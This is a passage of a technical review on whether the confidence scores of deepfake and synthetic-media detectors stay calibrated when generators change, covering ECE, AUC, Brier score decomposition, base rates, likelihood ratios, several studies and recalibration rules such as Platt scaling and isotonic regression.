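# Whether the confidence scores of synthetic media detectors stay calibrated as generators change

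## What a detector's score claims and how calibration is measured

Synthetic media detectors estimate whether AI made or altered an image, a video or a sound recording. Platforms use them to moderate content, identity-checking services to catch impostors, and journalists to verify footage. Most detectors return a score between 0 and 1, which users commonly read as the probability that the item is fake. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, points out that the score usually feeds a further decision, as when a moderation system escalates an item in proportion to its score or a verification workflow uses the score to pass or hold a file. A fake that scores 0.02 will miss the human review that a score of 0.55 might have triggered.

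A score of 0.9 can be read as a nine-in-ten chance that an item is fake only if the detector is calibrated, that is, if about 90% of all the items it scores at 0.9 are fake. Developers can train a detector only on the output of generators (the AI models and tools that produce synthetic media) that exist at the time. People then apply the detector to the output of later generators, often after a platform has compressed the file or someone has edited it. Under these conditions, a detector may still tell fakes from real items even though its scores are no longer accurate as probabilities, so its ability to separate the two and its calibration need to be measured separately.

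### From logit to score

Most current detectors are neural networks. The network reduces the pixels or sound samples of an item to a set of numerical features and combines these into a single number, the logit, which can take any value. A positive logit points towards "fake" and a negative one towards "real". A fixed formula, the sigmoid, then squeezes the logit into the range 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

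A logit of 0 becomes a score of 0.5, 2.2 becomes 0.9, and −2.2 becomes 0.1. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (Yang, Goenawan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule, which is that the detector labels an item fake when the score passes 0.5, or equivalently when the logit passes 0.

The sigmoid only guarantees that the score lies between 0 and 1. Any reason to treat the score as a probability comes from training, which adjusts the network to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. A fake scored 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.105, and a fake scored 0.1 receives a penalty of 2.30. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that the expected penalty is lowest when the score equals the true probability. If 70% of the items that look a certain way are fake, the score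 with the lowest expected penalty for them is 0.7.

Minimising a proper loss such as cross-entropy guarantees calibrated probabilities only when the search covers every possible predictor. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show how the guarantee can fail when the search is limited to a restricted family. In their example, half the cases are negative and spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half are positive and spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive is exactly 0.5 between −1 and 1, and outside that range the answer is certain. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so even the fit that minimises cross-entropy gives the middle cases a range of different probabilities when all of them should get 0.5.

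Large neural networks can fit almost any curve, but they can become overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that once a network labels nearly all its training items correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy penalty by becoming more confident. Moving a correct score from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. On new items, which the network sometimes gets wrong, this added confidence makes its scores too extreme. In one experiment on photographs in 100 categories, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% during part of the training, even as the probabilities for those images got worse, as measured by cross-entropy.

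This tendency has exceptions. Small networks in 2005 were well calibrated, the deeper ones of 2017 were not, and Błasiok and colleagues report that the next generation often was again. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibration in deep learning, likewise cites a comparison in which vision transformers, a newer type of image network, combined high accuracy with good calibration. Błasiok and colleagues attribute the improvement they report to the size of modern training sets, because with enough data, a low penalty in training means a low penalty on fresh items too. That explanation depends on the fresh items resembling the training items, an assumption that a new generator breaks. Detector developers have also seldom aimed for calibration. Dimitri, Tondi and Barni observe in *Enhancing Synthetic Generated-Images Detection through Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) that forensic tools for images mostly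 maximise accuracy, with no effort to make the output interpretable as a probability.

### Measuring calibration

A detector is calibrated if, for every score t, the share of fakes among items with that score equals t. Exact scores rarely repeat, so evaluators group items with similar scores, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1, and compare each group's average score with its share of fakes. A reliability diagram plots the share of fakes against the average score, so a calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. A point with an average score of 0.9 and a fake share of 0.7 means the detector overstates the chance that items in that group are fake.

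Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between score and observed frequency, with each group weighted by the number of items in it:

ECE = Σ (items in group / all items) × |share of fakes − average score|

Suppose a detector scores 100 items at 0.9, of which 70 are fake, and another 100 at 0.1, of which 30 are fake. The gap between the score and the fraction of fakes is 0.20 in both groups, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, it doesn't show the direction of the error. Here the high scores are too high and the low scores too low, but ECE would be the same if both groups erred the other way. ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups items by score.

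Many papers follow Guo and colleagues and compare the accuracy of the verdict with its confidence, so that a score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "real". Others compare the score with the share of items that are fake. *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* (2026) uses the first method for face-swap videos. It reports an ECE of 0.014 for its own detector, DISCERN, and 0.056 for a rival whose most confident verdicts were right less often than their confidence implied. The two methods agree in the example above, but they can give different results. If 80 of the items scored 0.9 were fake and none of those scored 0.1 were, the verdicts would be right 90% of the time at 90% confidence. The first method would give an error of zero, but each score would overstate the chance of a fake by 0.10. Someone who reads the score as the probability of a fake needs the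 error from the second method.

### Ranking, and the two parts of the Brier score

Research on detectors more often reports AUC, the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real item, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the worked example, 70 of the 100 fakes and 30 of the 100 real items scored 0.9. A random fake outscores a random real item 49% of the time and ties 42% of the time, so the AUC is 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70.

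Replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 and every 0.1 with 0.3 reduces ECE from 0.20 to zero. AUC stays at 0.70 because the items remain in the same order. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) states the general rule that any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores leaves the ROC curve, from which AUC is calculated, unchanged. The curve therefore measures discrimination but not calibration. Recalibration methods use the same fact when they fit a rule that converts a finished detector's scores into better probabilities.

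Real detectors can rank images well and still be poorly calibrated. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on a large collection of images from 42 recent generators. On the hardest part of the collection, a detector called LASTED had an AUC of 0.81, but nearly all images, real and fake, scored below 0.5, and only 12% of the fakes scored above it. Anyone reading the scores as probabilities would have judged most of the fakes to be probably real. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), a developer's paper on the commercial detector BitMind Forensics, reports both AUC and ECE. On a set of images from Facebook, the AUC was 0.999 and the ECE was 0.134. On a set of images that had circulated online in 2024, the AUC was lower, at 0.915, but the ECE was also lower, at 0.070, about half the Facebook figure.

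The Brier score takes in both properties. It is the average squared difference between the score and the truth, with 1 for fake and 0 for real, and lower is better. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out its standard division into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between scores and observed frequencies. Despite the name, a high value is bad. Resolution is the average squared distance between the share of fakes in each group and the share of fakes overall, so it rewards a detector for sorting items into groups that really differ. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, the share of fakes among the items being checked; with half fakes it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The worked example gives these values:

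| Scores | ECE | AUC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Rescaled (0.7 and 0.3) | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The detector in the last row ignores the item and always answers with the base rate, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless. A low ECE is therefore a reason to choose a detector only when there is also evidence that its scores separate cases. The detector in the first row can tell fakes apart, but its miscalibration cancels that benefit completely, and it gets the same Brier score as the one that ignores its input. Siegert constructs a case where miscalibration more than cancels the benefit. A forecaster gives exactly the right probability in five situations out of six, but says 1 in the sixth, where the true probability is 0.55. That one exaggeration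 makes the forecasts worse than repeating the average every time.

Biswas measured reliability and resolution for three face-forgery detectors, in 61 pairings of a detector with a generator. After recalibration with labelled items from the generator in question, the reliability term was at most 0.0054 in every pairing, whether the detector was good at spotting that generator's fakes or close to guessing. Resolution rose steeply with AUC, with a correlation of 0.87. Recalibration could therefore produce calibrated scores even for a detector that could barely discriminate, but those scores, like the ones in the last row of the table, did little to separate fake items from real ones.

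### The base rate and the likelihood ratio

Even a calibrated score is accurate at only one base rate, the share of fakes among the items being scored. Suppose a detector is calibrated on a collection in which half the items are fake. Among the items it scores at 0.9, there are nine fakes for every real one. Since the collection has equal numbers of both, a fake must be nine times as likely as a real item to get this score. That factor of nine is the score's likelihood ratio.

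Suppose a newsroom then uses the detector on a stream of pictures in which 1 in 100 is fake. Before the detector runs, the odds that a given picture is fake are 1 to 99. The score multiplies these odds by 9, giving 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. The probability that the picture is fake is therefore 1 in 12, about 8%. For example, 10,000 pictures would include 100 fakes and 9,900 real pictures. If 18% of the fakes and 2% of the real pictures get this score, 18 of the 216 pictures with the score are fake. The probability is lower only because fakes are rarer in this stream, not because the detector has malfunctioned or a new generator has appeared. For the probability to reach 90% in this stream, the original score would have to be about 0.999.

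The share of fakes among the items tested also affects how far a detector's verdicts can be trusted. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of detection and provenance methods, calculates that for a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real items, only about 48% of flagged items are synthetic when 1% of all items are fake. Fakes are even rarer in some uses. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) puts deepfake fraud at typically far below 1% of interactions. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a likelihood ratio of 9 gives a probability of less than 1% that an item is fake.

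Test sets often have the opposite composition. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a benchmark of commercial and open detectors, uses a set that is 79% fake, so a tool that answers "fake" to everything gets 79% accuracy. Three of the models it tested recognised almost none of the real images as real. AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of fakes, because it compares one random fake with one random real item. ECE can change with that proportion, and for the rescaled detector in the table it rises from zero when half the items are fake to 0.41 when 1% are, with nothing else changed.

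Forensic scientists handle this difficulty by reporting a likelihood ratio and leaving the base rate to whoever decides the case. A ratio of 3 means the detector's score is three times as likely if the file is fake as if it is real, whatever the share of fakes, and a ratio of 1 favours neither side. The vast majority of experts in forensic inference and statistics advocate this framework, according to *What is the best way to present LRs* (2025), a review of research on how people understand these ratios. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) applies it to cloned voices and stresses that a score between 0 and 1 is not itself a likelihood ratio and must be converted into one.

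A likelihood ratio measures only how strongly the evidence supports one chosen hypothesis over another. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) reports a test in which two practising forensic voice examiners assessed genuine and cloned recordings using their standard ratio, which compares "same speaker" with "different speakers". Two of four fully synthetic recordings received ratios in the range of the genuine ones, and the examiners' final conclusions did not flag them as synthetic. With so few recordings, the result shows only that this error can happen, but the cause is not specific to these recordings, since a good clone sounds like the same speaker. The paper recommends using a detector's score in a forensic opinion only after validation and calibration under conditions like those of the case.

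### Three kinds of shift

That condition is hard to meet because of shift, meaning any difference between the items used to train or calibrate a detector and those it meets in use. Yang and colleagues write down what shift does to the logit. If the real images stay as they were, the correct logit for an item is

old logit + ln(frequency of such items among new fakes / frequency among old fakes) + ln(new odds of a fake / old odds of a fake)

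A changed base rate affects only the last term, which is the same for every item. If the share of fakes falls from half to 1 in 100, that term falls by 4.6. The logit of 2.2 behind a score of 0.9 then becomes −2.4, which the sigmoid converts to the same 8% as before. The likelihood ratio does not change, so anyone with a fair estimate of the new base rate can correct the scores without collecting new items. Estimating the base rate may be harder, since the true labels of a live stream are unknown.

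A new generator changes the middle term, and therefore the likelihood ratio. The term can vary from item to item, and calculating it requires some knowledge of the new generator's output. Yang and colleagues show this with CNNSpot, a detector trained on images from a single older generator, ProGAN. Fakes from generators it wasn't trained on, including Midjourney, received systematically lower logits, and many fell on the "real" side of zero. A low score from such a detector may only mean that the traces it learned to detect are missing.

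Compressing, resizing or screenshotting files breaks the condition attached to the formula because it alters real items as well as fake ones. Gushchin and colleagues found that even mild processing sharply reduced detectors' performance, largely because more real images scored as fake. This error is in the opposite direction from CNNSpot's. When a compressed file comes from a new generator and appears in a stream where fakes are rare, all three shifts affect the single score the user sees.

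Researchers disagree about what this means for detectors in use. Some think that scores stop being probabilities once the generator changes, others that recalibration can repair them, and others that a detector should withhold a score when there isn't enough evidence to support it. The answer depends on whether new generators distort the logits consistently enough for a simple rule to correct the distortion, whether anyone can get suitable examples of their output in time, and whether the detector's output gives any sign that an item is outside the range it can assess reliably.

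## The view that scores stop being probabilities when the generator changes

On the most sceptical view, a detector's score is a probability only for the generators on which someone has checked it. When fakes start to come from another generator, the detector still returns a number between 0 and 1, but that number may no longer be close to the share of fakes among the items that receive it. This can happen solely because the new fakes get different scores from the old ones, even if the detector is working properly and the real images haven't changed.

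### How a correct score becomes wrong

Suppose a detector scores 500 real images and 500 fakes from a familiar generator. It gives scores around 0.1 to 450 real images and 50 fakes, and scores around 0.9 to the other 50 real images and 450 fakes. These scores are calibrated, because a tenth of the images scored around 0.1 are fake, as are nine tenths of those scored around 0.9.

Then the fakes start coming from a new generator, whose images lack most of the traces that the detector learned to find, and 450 of the 500 fall in the band around 0.1. The real images and their scores haven't changed, so this band now holds 450 real images and 450 fakes. The probability that an image in this band is fake has risen from 10% to 50%, but the score is still 0.1. The upper band now holds 50 images of each kind, so an image that scores 0.9 also has a 50% probability of being fake.

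A milder change, in which the new fakes split evenly between the bands, produces about half the error:

| Fakes scored 0.1 / 0.9 | Fake share at 0.1 | Fake share at 0.9 | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 450 (familiar generator) | 10% | 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 250 / 250 | 36% | 83% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 450 / 50 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Correcting for the base rate would not help, because half of the images are fake in every row. The likelihood ratio has changed. A score of 0.1 used to be nine times as likely for a real image as for a fake, but in the last row it is equally likely for both, so it is no longer evidence either way. The user would not notice anything odd, since a stream of mostly real images would also produce a run of low scores.

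The example assumes that unfamiliar fakes get low scores, and several experiments support this. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) describes a network trained only on images from Stable Diffusion. When tested on the same generator, it misclassified 19 of 8,000 fakes and 14 of 8,000 natural images. Its accuracy fell sharply on four other generators, including Midjourney and BigGAN, and most of the errors were fakes that it classified as natural.

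A badly placed threshold cannot fully explain such errors. If the new fakes still scored higher than real images but no longer passed 0.5, a lower threshold would separate the two. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023), researchers gave a trained detector the threshold that worked best on each test set, an advantage no user has. It still averaged only 76% accuracy, against 84% for a method that compared each image with its nearest neighbours among labelled examples. Moving a threshold does not change the order of the scores, so the detector must have scored some fakes below some real images. The researchers concluded that the trained network relied on a particular set of fake patterns and had no other way to recognise fakes that lacked them.

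Modern commercial detectors have similar gaps, though fewer of them. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* reports tests of BitMind's detector on 21 image generators. The hardest to detect was Hourglass, which generates images directly in pixels. On Hourglass, the detector's AUC was 0.856 and its Brier score was 0.234, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. Its AUC was at least 0.999 on every generator in the panel that works in a compressed representation and then decodes it into pixels. The developers suspect that the detector relies partly on traces left by the decoding step. They add that this rule has exceptions, since the detector also recognised images from Imagen 3, whose predecessors worked in pixels.

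### Sixty-one pairings of detector and generator

Biswas measured how large the resulting errors are in three real detectors: two convolutional networks, Xception and EfficientNet-B4, and a vision transformer based on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. All three had been trained on face swaps, in which software replaces one person's face with another's. Biswas tested them on DF40, a collection that also includes reenactment, where one person's movements drive another's face, and entirely synthetic faces. Xception was tested on 21 generators and the other two detectors on 20 each, for a total of 61 pairs of detector and generator.

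Before recalibration, ECE ranged from 0.02 in the best pairing to 0.58 in the worst. The worse a detector was at telling a generator's fakes from real faces, as measured by AUC, the further its scores were from the true frequencies. This relationship was almost linear, with a correlation between ECE and AUC of −0.98 for each convolutional network and −0.95 for the transformer.

Recalibrating the detector before deployment may not prevent this. Biswas simulated that step by fitting a recalibration rule for Xception on six face-swap generators of the kind the detector already handled well, then applying the rule unchanged to the scores for all 21 generators. The recalibrated scores had an average ECE of 0.033 on generators where AUC exceeded 0.85, and 0.451 where AUC was below 0.60. Three standard kinds of recalibration rule gave almost the same results, with errors within 0.01 of each other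 on each generator.

Four of the generators show the range of results for Xception. The last column gives the error when Biswas fitted a new rule to labelled items from the generator in question and tested it on different people's faces:

| Generator | AUC | Raw ECE | ECE with frozen calibrator | ECE with labels from that generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blendface (face swap) | 0.943 | 0.081 | 0.040 | 0.017 |
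| ddim (invented faces) | 0.766 | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.018 |
| DiT (invented faces) | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.432 | 0.015 |
| pixart (invented faces) | 0.433 | 0.580 | 0.514 | 0.024 |

The frozen calibrator halved the error for blendface, one of the generators used to fit it, but removed only about a tenth of the error for DiT and pixart. For another generator, rddm, it doubled the error from 0.150 to 0.303. An operator who relied on a calibration certificate based on familiar fakes would therefore not have known that errors exceeded 0.4 on unfamiliar ones.

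DiT and pixart may produce images on which any detector would be poorly calibrated. To separate the effect of the detector from that of the images, Biswas took four generators on which the face-swap version of Xception had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.95, and scored the same images with a version trained on reenactment. AUC dropped to between 0.26 and 0.46, and calibration error rose. The images were identical, so they can't explain the difference. But the two versions differ in everything they learned from their training data, so the experiment does not prove that weak discrimination is the sole cause.

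The pattern also appeared, though less closely, in a small collection of footage of actors that Biswas had not used to fit anything. The three detectors' raw errors on this footage were between 0.22 and 0.29. Two were in the range predicted from their AUC, and the third was below it. Among the 16 actors who appeared in both real and manipulated footage, the correlation between AUC and ECE ranged from −0.63 for the transformer to −0.89 for Xception.

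### Labels and release dates

The last column of the table is evidence against the strongest version of the sceptical view, that scores for an unfamiliar generator cannot be probabilities at all. Recalibration with labelled items from the generator itself reduced ECE to between 0.008 and 0.060 in all 61 pairings. (An earlier version of the paper reported that this failed for weak detectors, but that result disappeared once Biswas corrected the ECE calculation.) About 100 labelled frames were enough to bring the median error to between 0.03 and 0.05, even for a detector that ranked most fakes below most real images. The error stayed at or below 0.08 in nine out of ten repetitions with different frames.

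The repair achieves little, though, for a detector that is close to guessing. In this test collection 83% of the frames were fake, so calibrated scores for DiT, where the AUC was 0.521, would be close to 83% for every face. Those scores would be badly wrong in a stream with a different share of fakes. To collect the 100 labels, someone must also know that a new generator is in use, get hold of its output and pair it with suitable real items. Until then, the operator has only the raw scores or the frozen calibrator.

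Scores went wrong on fakes that were unlike the detector's training material, whether or not the fakes were recent. Biswas had expected calibration to worsen over time, and the later of the 21 generators, released between 2016 and 2024, were somewhat harder to detect. But the raw error correlated only weakly with release date (0.30), and the correlation fell to 0.01 once AUC was held fixed. Wav2lip, a lip-synchronising tool from 2019, produced a raw error of 0.51, while facedancer, a face-swap tool from 2023, produced one of 0.07.

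The evidence for an effect of age is weaker for the frozen calibrator. With AUC held fixed, the correlation with release date was 0.36, which was not statistically significant. But with only 21 generators, such a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### How much the correlation proves

A correlation of −0.98 is unusually strong, but part of it is arithmetic, because a detector that stays confident while making more mistakes must show a larger gap between confidence and accuracy. In the worked example, the real images keep their scores and only the fakes move from the upper band to the lower one. AUC and ECE then both depend on the number of fakes that moved, and in all three rows of the table ECE equals 0.90 minus AUC, so their correlation is exactly −1 by construction. Biswas's design was similar, because the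 real frames for the DF40 generators all came from one collection of celebrity videos.

On the generators they handled worst, these three detectors gave average scores well below 83%, the share of frames that were fake, as if most of the fakes were real faces. If they had instead given unfamiliar fakes scores close to the base rate, their AUC would have fallen without much increase in ECE.

This shift in the average accounts for most of the raw error, with a median of 78% across the pairings. It is easier to correct than errors that vary from score to score, because adding one constant to every logit removes much of it. Yang and colleagues set out to correct this kind of systematic error in the logit. After Biswas fitted the best constant for each generator, the remaining error averaged 0.21 where AUC was below 0.60 and 0.05 where it was above 0.85. The scores therefore had the wrong spread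 as well as the wrong average. Fitting the constant also required labeled samples from the new generator.

The high share of fakes inflates some of the ECE values. A detector that gave every item a score of 0.25 would have an ECE of 0.58 on a collection that is 83% fake, but 0.25 on a balanced one. Biswas repeated the analysis on balanced samples and still found correlations between AUC and ECE of −0.85 to −0.99, although the size of the errors would change.

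ECE could even hide the problem when fakes are rare. Suppose a stream contains 9,900 real images and 100 fakes, each split between the two bands as in the worked example. With the familiar generator, 10 of the 8,920 images in the lower band are fake (0.11%), compared with 90 of 9,000 (1%) with the new one. The risk of a fake in that band has risen ninefold, but a score adjusted to the original rate would be wrong by less than 0.01. An auditor who looked only at ECE would see almost no change, although the detector would be missing nine in ten fakes.

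The frozen calibrator's figures of 0.033 and 0.451 compare known generators with unknown ones. All five generators with an AUC above 0.85 were among the six that Biswas used to fit the calibrator, so the lower figure describes familiar generators with new faces. Operators need this comparison, but it can't show that a frozen calibrator would stay accurate on an unknown generator with a high AUC. The 15 generators left out of the fitting provide better evidence. Among them, the correlation between AUC and error was −0.96, but none had an AUC above 0.83.

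Results from BitMind's detector suggest that AUC and calibration error are less closely related elsewhere. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* gives both AUC and ECE for fourteen test conditions, and their correlation works out to about −0.5. On videos that had circulated online in 2024, AUC was 0.822 and ECE was 0.083. On a large set of mostly fake and often degraded face images, AUC was higher (0.872), but ECE was 0.479, about the same as Xception's ECE on DiT, where Xception performed close to chance. These conditions differ in the share of fakes, how the files were processed and which model was used, whereas Biswas varied little except the generator. An operator's data will differ in all these ways at once, so a good AUC on a new source is weak evidence that the scores are calibrated there.

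Biswas's collection also ends in 2024 and contains only faces. The BitMind developers froze an image model and a video model in November 2025 and tested them on newer generators absent from their training, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 for video. AUC was 0.842 for images and 0.864 for video, well below the detector's best results but far better than guessing. The developers did not publish ECE for this test. In Biswas's study, Xception had raw calibration errors of roughly 0.07 to 0.16 on generators where its AUC was between 0.80 and 0.90. If the same relation held for the BitMind models, their scores on these newer generators would be noticeably wrong but not worthless.

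### Confident errors on home video

The sceptical view would be much weaker if detectors became less confident when they were likely to be wrong, because users could then discount the doubtful scores. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) examined this in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, using 95 detectors made by training 32 designs on up to three collections of deepfakes each. The researchers asked 100 volunteers to film themselves at home doing ordinary things, such as drinking from a mug, and made face swaps of the 500 resulting videos with FaceFusion, a publicly available tool.

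The detectors were right 53.7% of the time on average on these home videos and their fakes, when guessing would give 50%. Even detectors that were accurate on familiar material did poorly. For example, SPSL, which was trained on DF40, classified 93% of a separate sample of DF40 videos correctly but only 53% of the home videos.

The detectors' confidence averaged 0.815 when the verdict was right and 0.798 when it was wrong, so a user who saw a confidence of 80% would have learned almost nothing about whether to believe the verdict. The people who judged the same videos were better at recognising their doubtful cases. Their confidence averaged 0.901 when right and 0.767 when wrong.

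Postiglione and colleagues nevertheless report an ECE of 0.104 and a Brier score of 0.065 for the detectors on home video, which would suggest fairly good probabilities. Neither figure can describe the individual predictions. Weighting the two confidence figures by how often the detectors were right and wrong gives an average confidence of

0.537 × 0.815 + 0.463 × 0.798 = 0.807

which is 0.27 higher than their accuracy. ECE can't be smaller than this overall gap, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel in it.

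The Brier score fails a similar check. According to the same paper, 31.7% of individual predictions missed the truth by more than 0.7. Those predictions alone contribute more than 0.317 × 0.7², or 0.155, to the average squared error. The confidence figures imply a still higher minimum. Wrong verdicts missed by 0.798 on average and right ones by 0.185, and an average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so the Brier score must be at least

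0.463 × 0.798² + 0.537 × 0.185² = 0.31

A detector that always answered 0.5 would do better, with 0.25.

The published figures don't fit a combined prediction either, which the researchers made by averaging all the detectors' scores for each video. That prediction was wrong on 39% of the home videos. A wrong verdict is off by at least 0.5, a squared error of at least 0.25, so the Brier score would be at least 0.39 × 0.25, or 0.098. The paper doesn't state what the ECE and Brier figures average over, and the researchers promised to release the code, which might show this, only on publication.

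Another result in the paper supports the confidence figures over the calibration figures. The researchers computed an overconfidence score by rescaling confidence from the range 0.5–1 to the range 0–1 and subtracting accuracy. With an average confidence of 0.807 and an accuracy of 0.537, this formula gives 0.077, close to the average of 0.076 across the paper's four groups of detectors. The score is small because of the rescaling. Without it, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.27.

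The correction affects the paper's comparison of detectors with people, which found the two about equally miscalibrated on home video, with ECEs of 0.103 and 0.104. By the same calculation, people's average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.09, a third of the gap for detectors.

The study is limited as evidence about new generators. The home videos also differed from the training material in lighting, camera movement and how much of the face was visible, so the confident errors can't be attributed to the generator alone. Some of the FaceFusion models also belong to a family of face-swap tools that DF40 contains. The video was real in all seven cases where the detectors' combined score was off by more than 0.7 and the humans' combined score was not.

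### When measured uncertainty stays moderate

In *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) tested detectors more directly on an unseen generator. They trained the detectors on real videos and four of the five manipulation methods in a standard collection, then tested them on the fifth. They used Bayesian networks, which run each item through many slightly different versions of the detector and average the results. Such networks should become less certain on unfamiliar material, because training has not constrained the versions to give similar results on it. They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is 0 for complete certainty and 0.693 for an even split between real and fake.

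They compared ResNet18, a general image network, with FakeCatcher, which looks for the faint colour changes that blood flow causes in a real face:

| Method left out of training | ResNet18 accuracy | ResNet18 uncertainty | FakeCatcher accuracy | FakeCatcher uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 97.8% | 0.074 | 96.1% | 0.143 |
| Face2Face | 91.3% | 0.179 | 70.3% | 0.219 |
| FaceShifter | 46.8% | 0.246 | 71.9% | 0.231 |
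| FaceSwap | 18.3% | 0.193 | 83.4% | 0.225 |
| NeuralTextures | 70.9% | 0.252 | 67.9% | 0.215 |

ResNet18 classified only 18% of the unseen FaceSwap items correctly, yet its uncertainty was lower than on NeuralTextures, where it got 71% right. Its average entropy on FaceSwap was 0.193, which implies an average confidence of between 86% and 95%. The same kind of network trained on FaceSwap was right 94% of the time, with an uncertainty of 0.097. Leaving FaceSwap out of training therefore doubled the uncertainty, but it remained far below the level of a 50/50 guess.

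The leave-one-out test used only fakes, so it doesn't measure calibration error on a stream of real and fake videos. If we assume that the network correctly passes 95% of real videos, then in a stream with equal numbers of real and FaceSwap videos, it would label 95 of every 100 real videos and 82 of every 100 FaceSwap videos as real. Of the videos labeled real, 46% would be fake, which is close to the 50% in the worked example.

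Kose and colleagues are more hopeful. In their experiments they see a strong correlation between uncertainty and performance on unseen generators, and they recommend extra checks when uncertainty is high. The ResNet18 results give this some support, since its uncertainty was lowest on DeepFakes, the method it handled best. But the correlation between its accuracy and its uncertainty over the five methods is only about −0.5, and the method that breaks this pattern is the one where a warning was most needed. The experiments also included no deepfakes made with diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, and the researchers say how to evaluate these is an open question.

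Biswas dates FaceSwap to 2016, making it the oldest of the 21 generators in that study. Xception, which was trained on face swaps, detected it with an AUC of 0.892 and a raw error of only 0.069. FakeCatcher identified 83% of FaceSwap's output without having seen any in training. Whether a generator counts as new depends on what the detector has learned to look for, so an operator could not use a list of recently released generators to decide which scores to distrust.

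## The view that recalibration can repair the scores

A new generator's fakes may score lower than they should but still mostly score higher than real images. The detector's scores can then still be used to tell the two apart, and only their scale is wrong. Supporters of recalibration think this is common, and that correcting the scale is an easy substitute for retraining the detector whenever a new generator appears.

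An experiment at the University of Siena shows how much error can come from the scale of a detector's scores. Dimitri and colleagues trained a detector on images from four generators and tested it on images from the same generators that they had collected elsewhere. The AUC was about 0.94, but at the usual threshold of 0.5, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on fakes and on real images) was only 71%. A recalibration rule they fitted on 960 labelled images raised it to 86% without changing the order of the scores.

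### Four recalibration rules

To recalibrate a detector, an operator runs it on labelled items and uses the results to fit a rule that adjusts its scores. The common methods differ in how flexible this rule is.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number. Dividing by 2 turns logits of 2.2 and −2.2 into 1.1 and −1.1, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. The method suits a detector that is too confident in both directions, and it needs few labelled items because the operator estimates only one number. But a logit of 0 stays at 0, so no score can cross 0.5. If most of a new generator's fakes score 0.1, the detector will still label them real.

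Platt scaling fits a slope and a constant:

new logit = slope × old logit + constant

The slope controls how confident the scores are, and the constant shifts them all towards "fake" or "real". With a slope of 0.5 and a constant of 1, a logit of −2 becomes 0, which raises the score from 0.12 to 0.5. A negative slope reverses the order of the scores, which helped in a case Biswas found. The version of Xception trained on reenactment had an AUC of 0.26 on StyleGAN2 faces, so it usually scored fakes below real faces. The fitted slope was −0.17, and ECE after recalibration was 0.04. Reversing the order also raises the AUC from 0.26 to 0.74, but without labels the operator would have had no reason to do it.

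Beta calibration can correct high and low scores by different amounts. In the form that Dimitri and colleagues give, it fits two numbers, β and γ:

new logit = β × ln(score) − γ × ln(1 − score)

If β and γ are equal, this is temperature scaling. With β = 0.5 and γ = 1, a score of 0.9 hardly changes, but a score of 0.1 rises to 0.26. This rule suits a detector that is usually right when it reports a fake but misses many fakes. The standard version adds a constant as a third parameter.

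Isotonic regression assumes no formula and requires only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Suppose eight items, in order of score, have the labels real, real, fake, real, real, fake, fake, fake. The third item breaks the rule because it is fake and the next two are real. The method pools these three items and gives each a probability of 1/3, the share that are fake. The resulting probabilities are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1, 1. Because the method is so flexible, it assigns the last three scores a probability of 1 on the evidence of only three items. Biswas therefore defaulted to isotonic regression with at least 1,000 calibration items and to Platt scaling with fewer, although about 100 labelled frames were enough for beta calibration in that study.

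All four methods calculate the probability from the score alone, so two items with the same score always get the same probability. If a new generator's fakes get the same range of scores as real images, recalibration can only move those scores towards the base rate.

### Adding one constant to every logit

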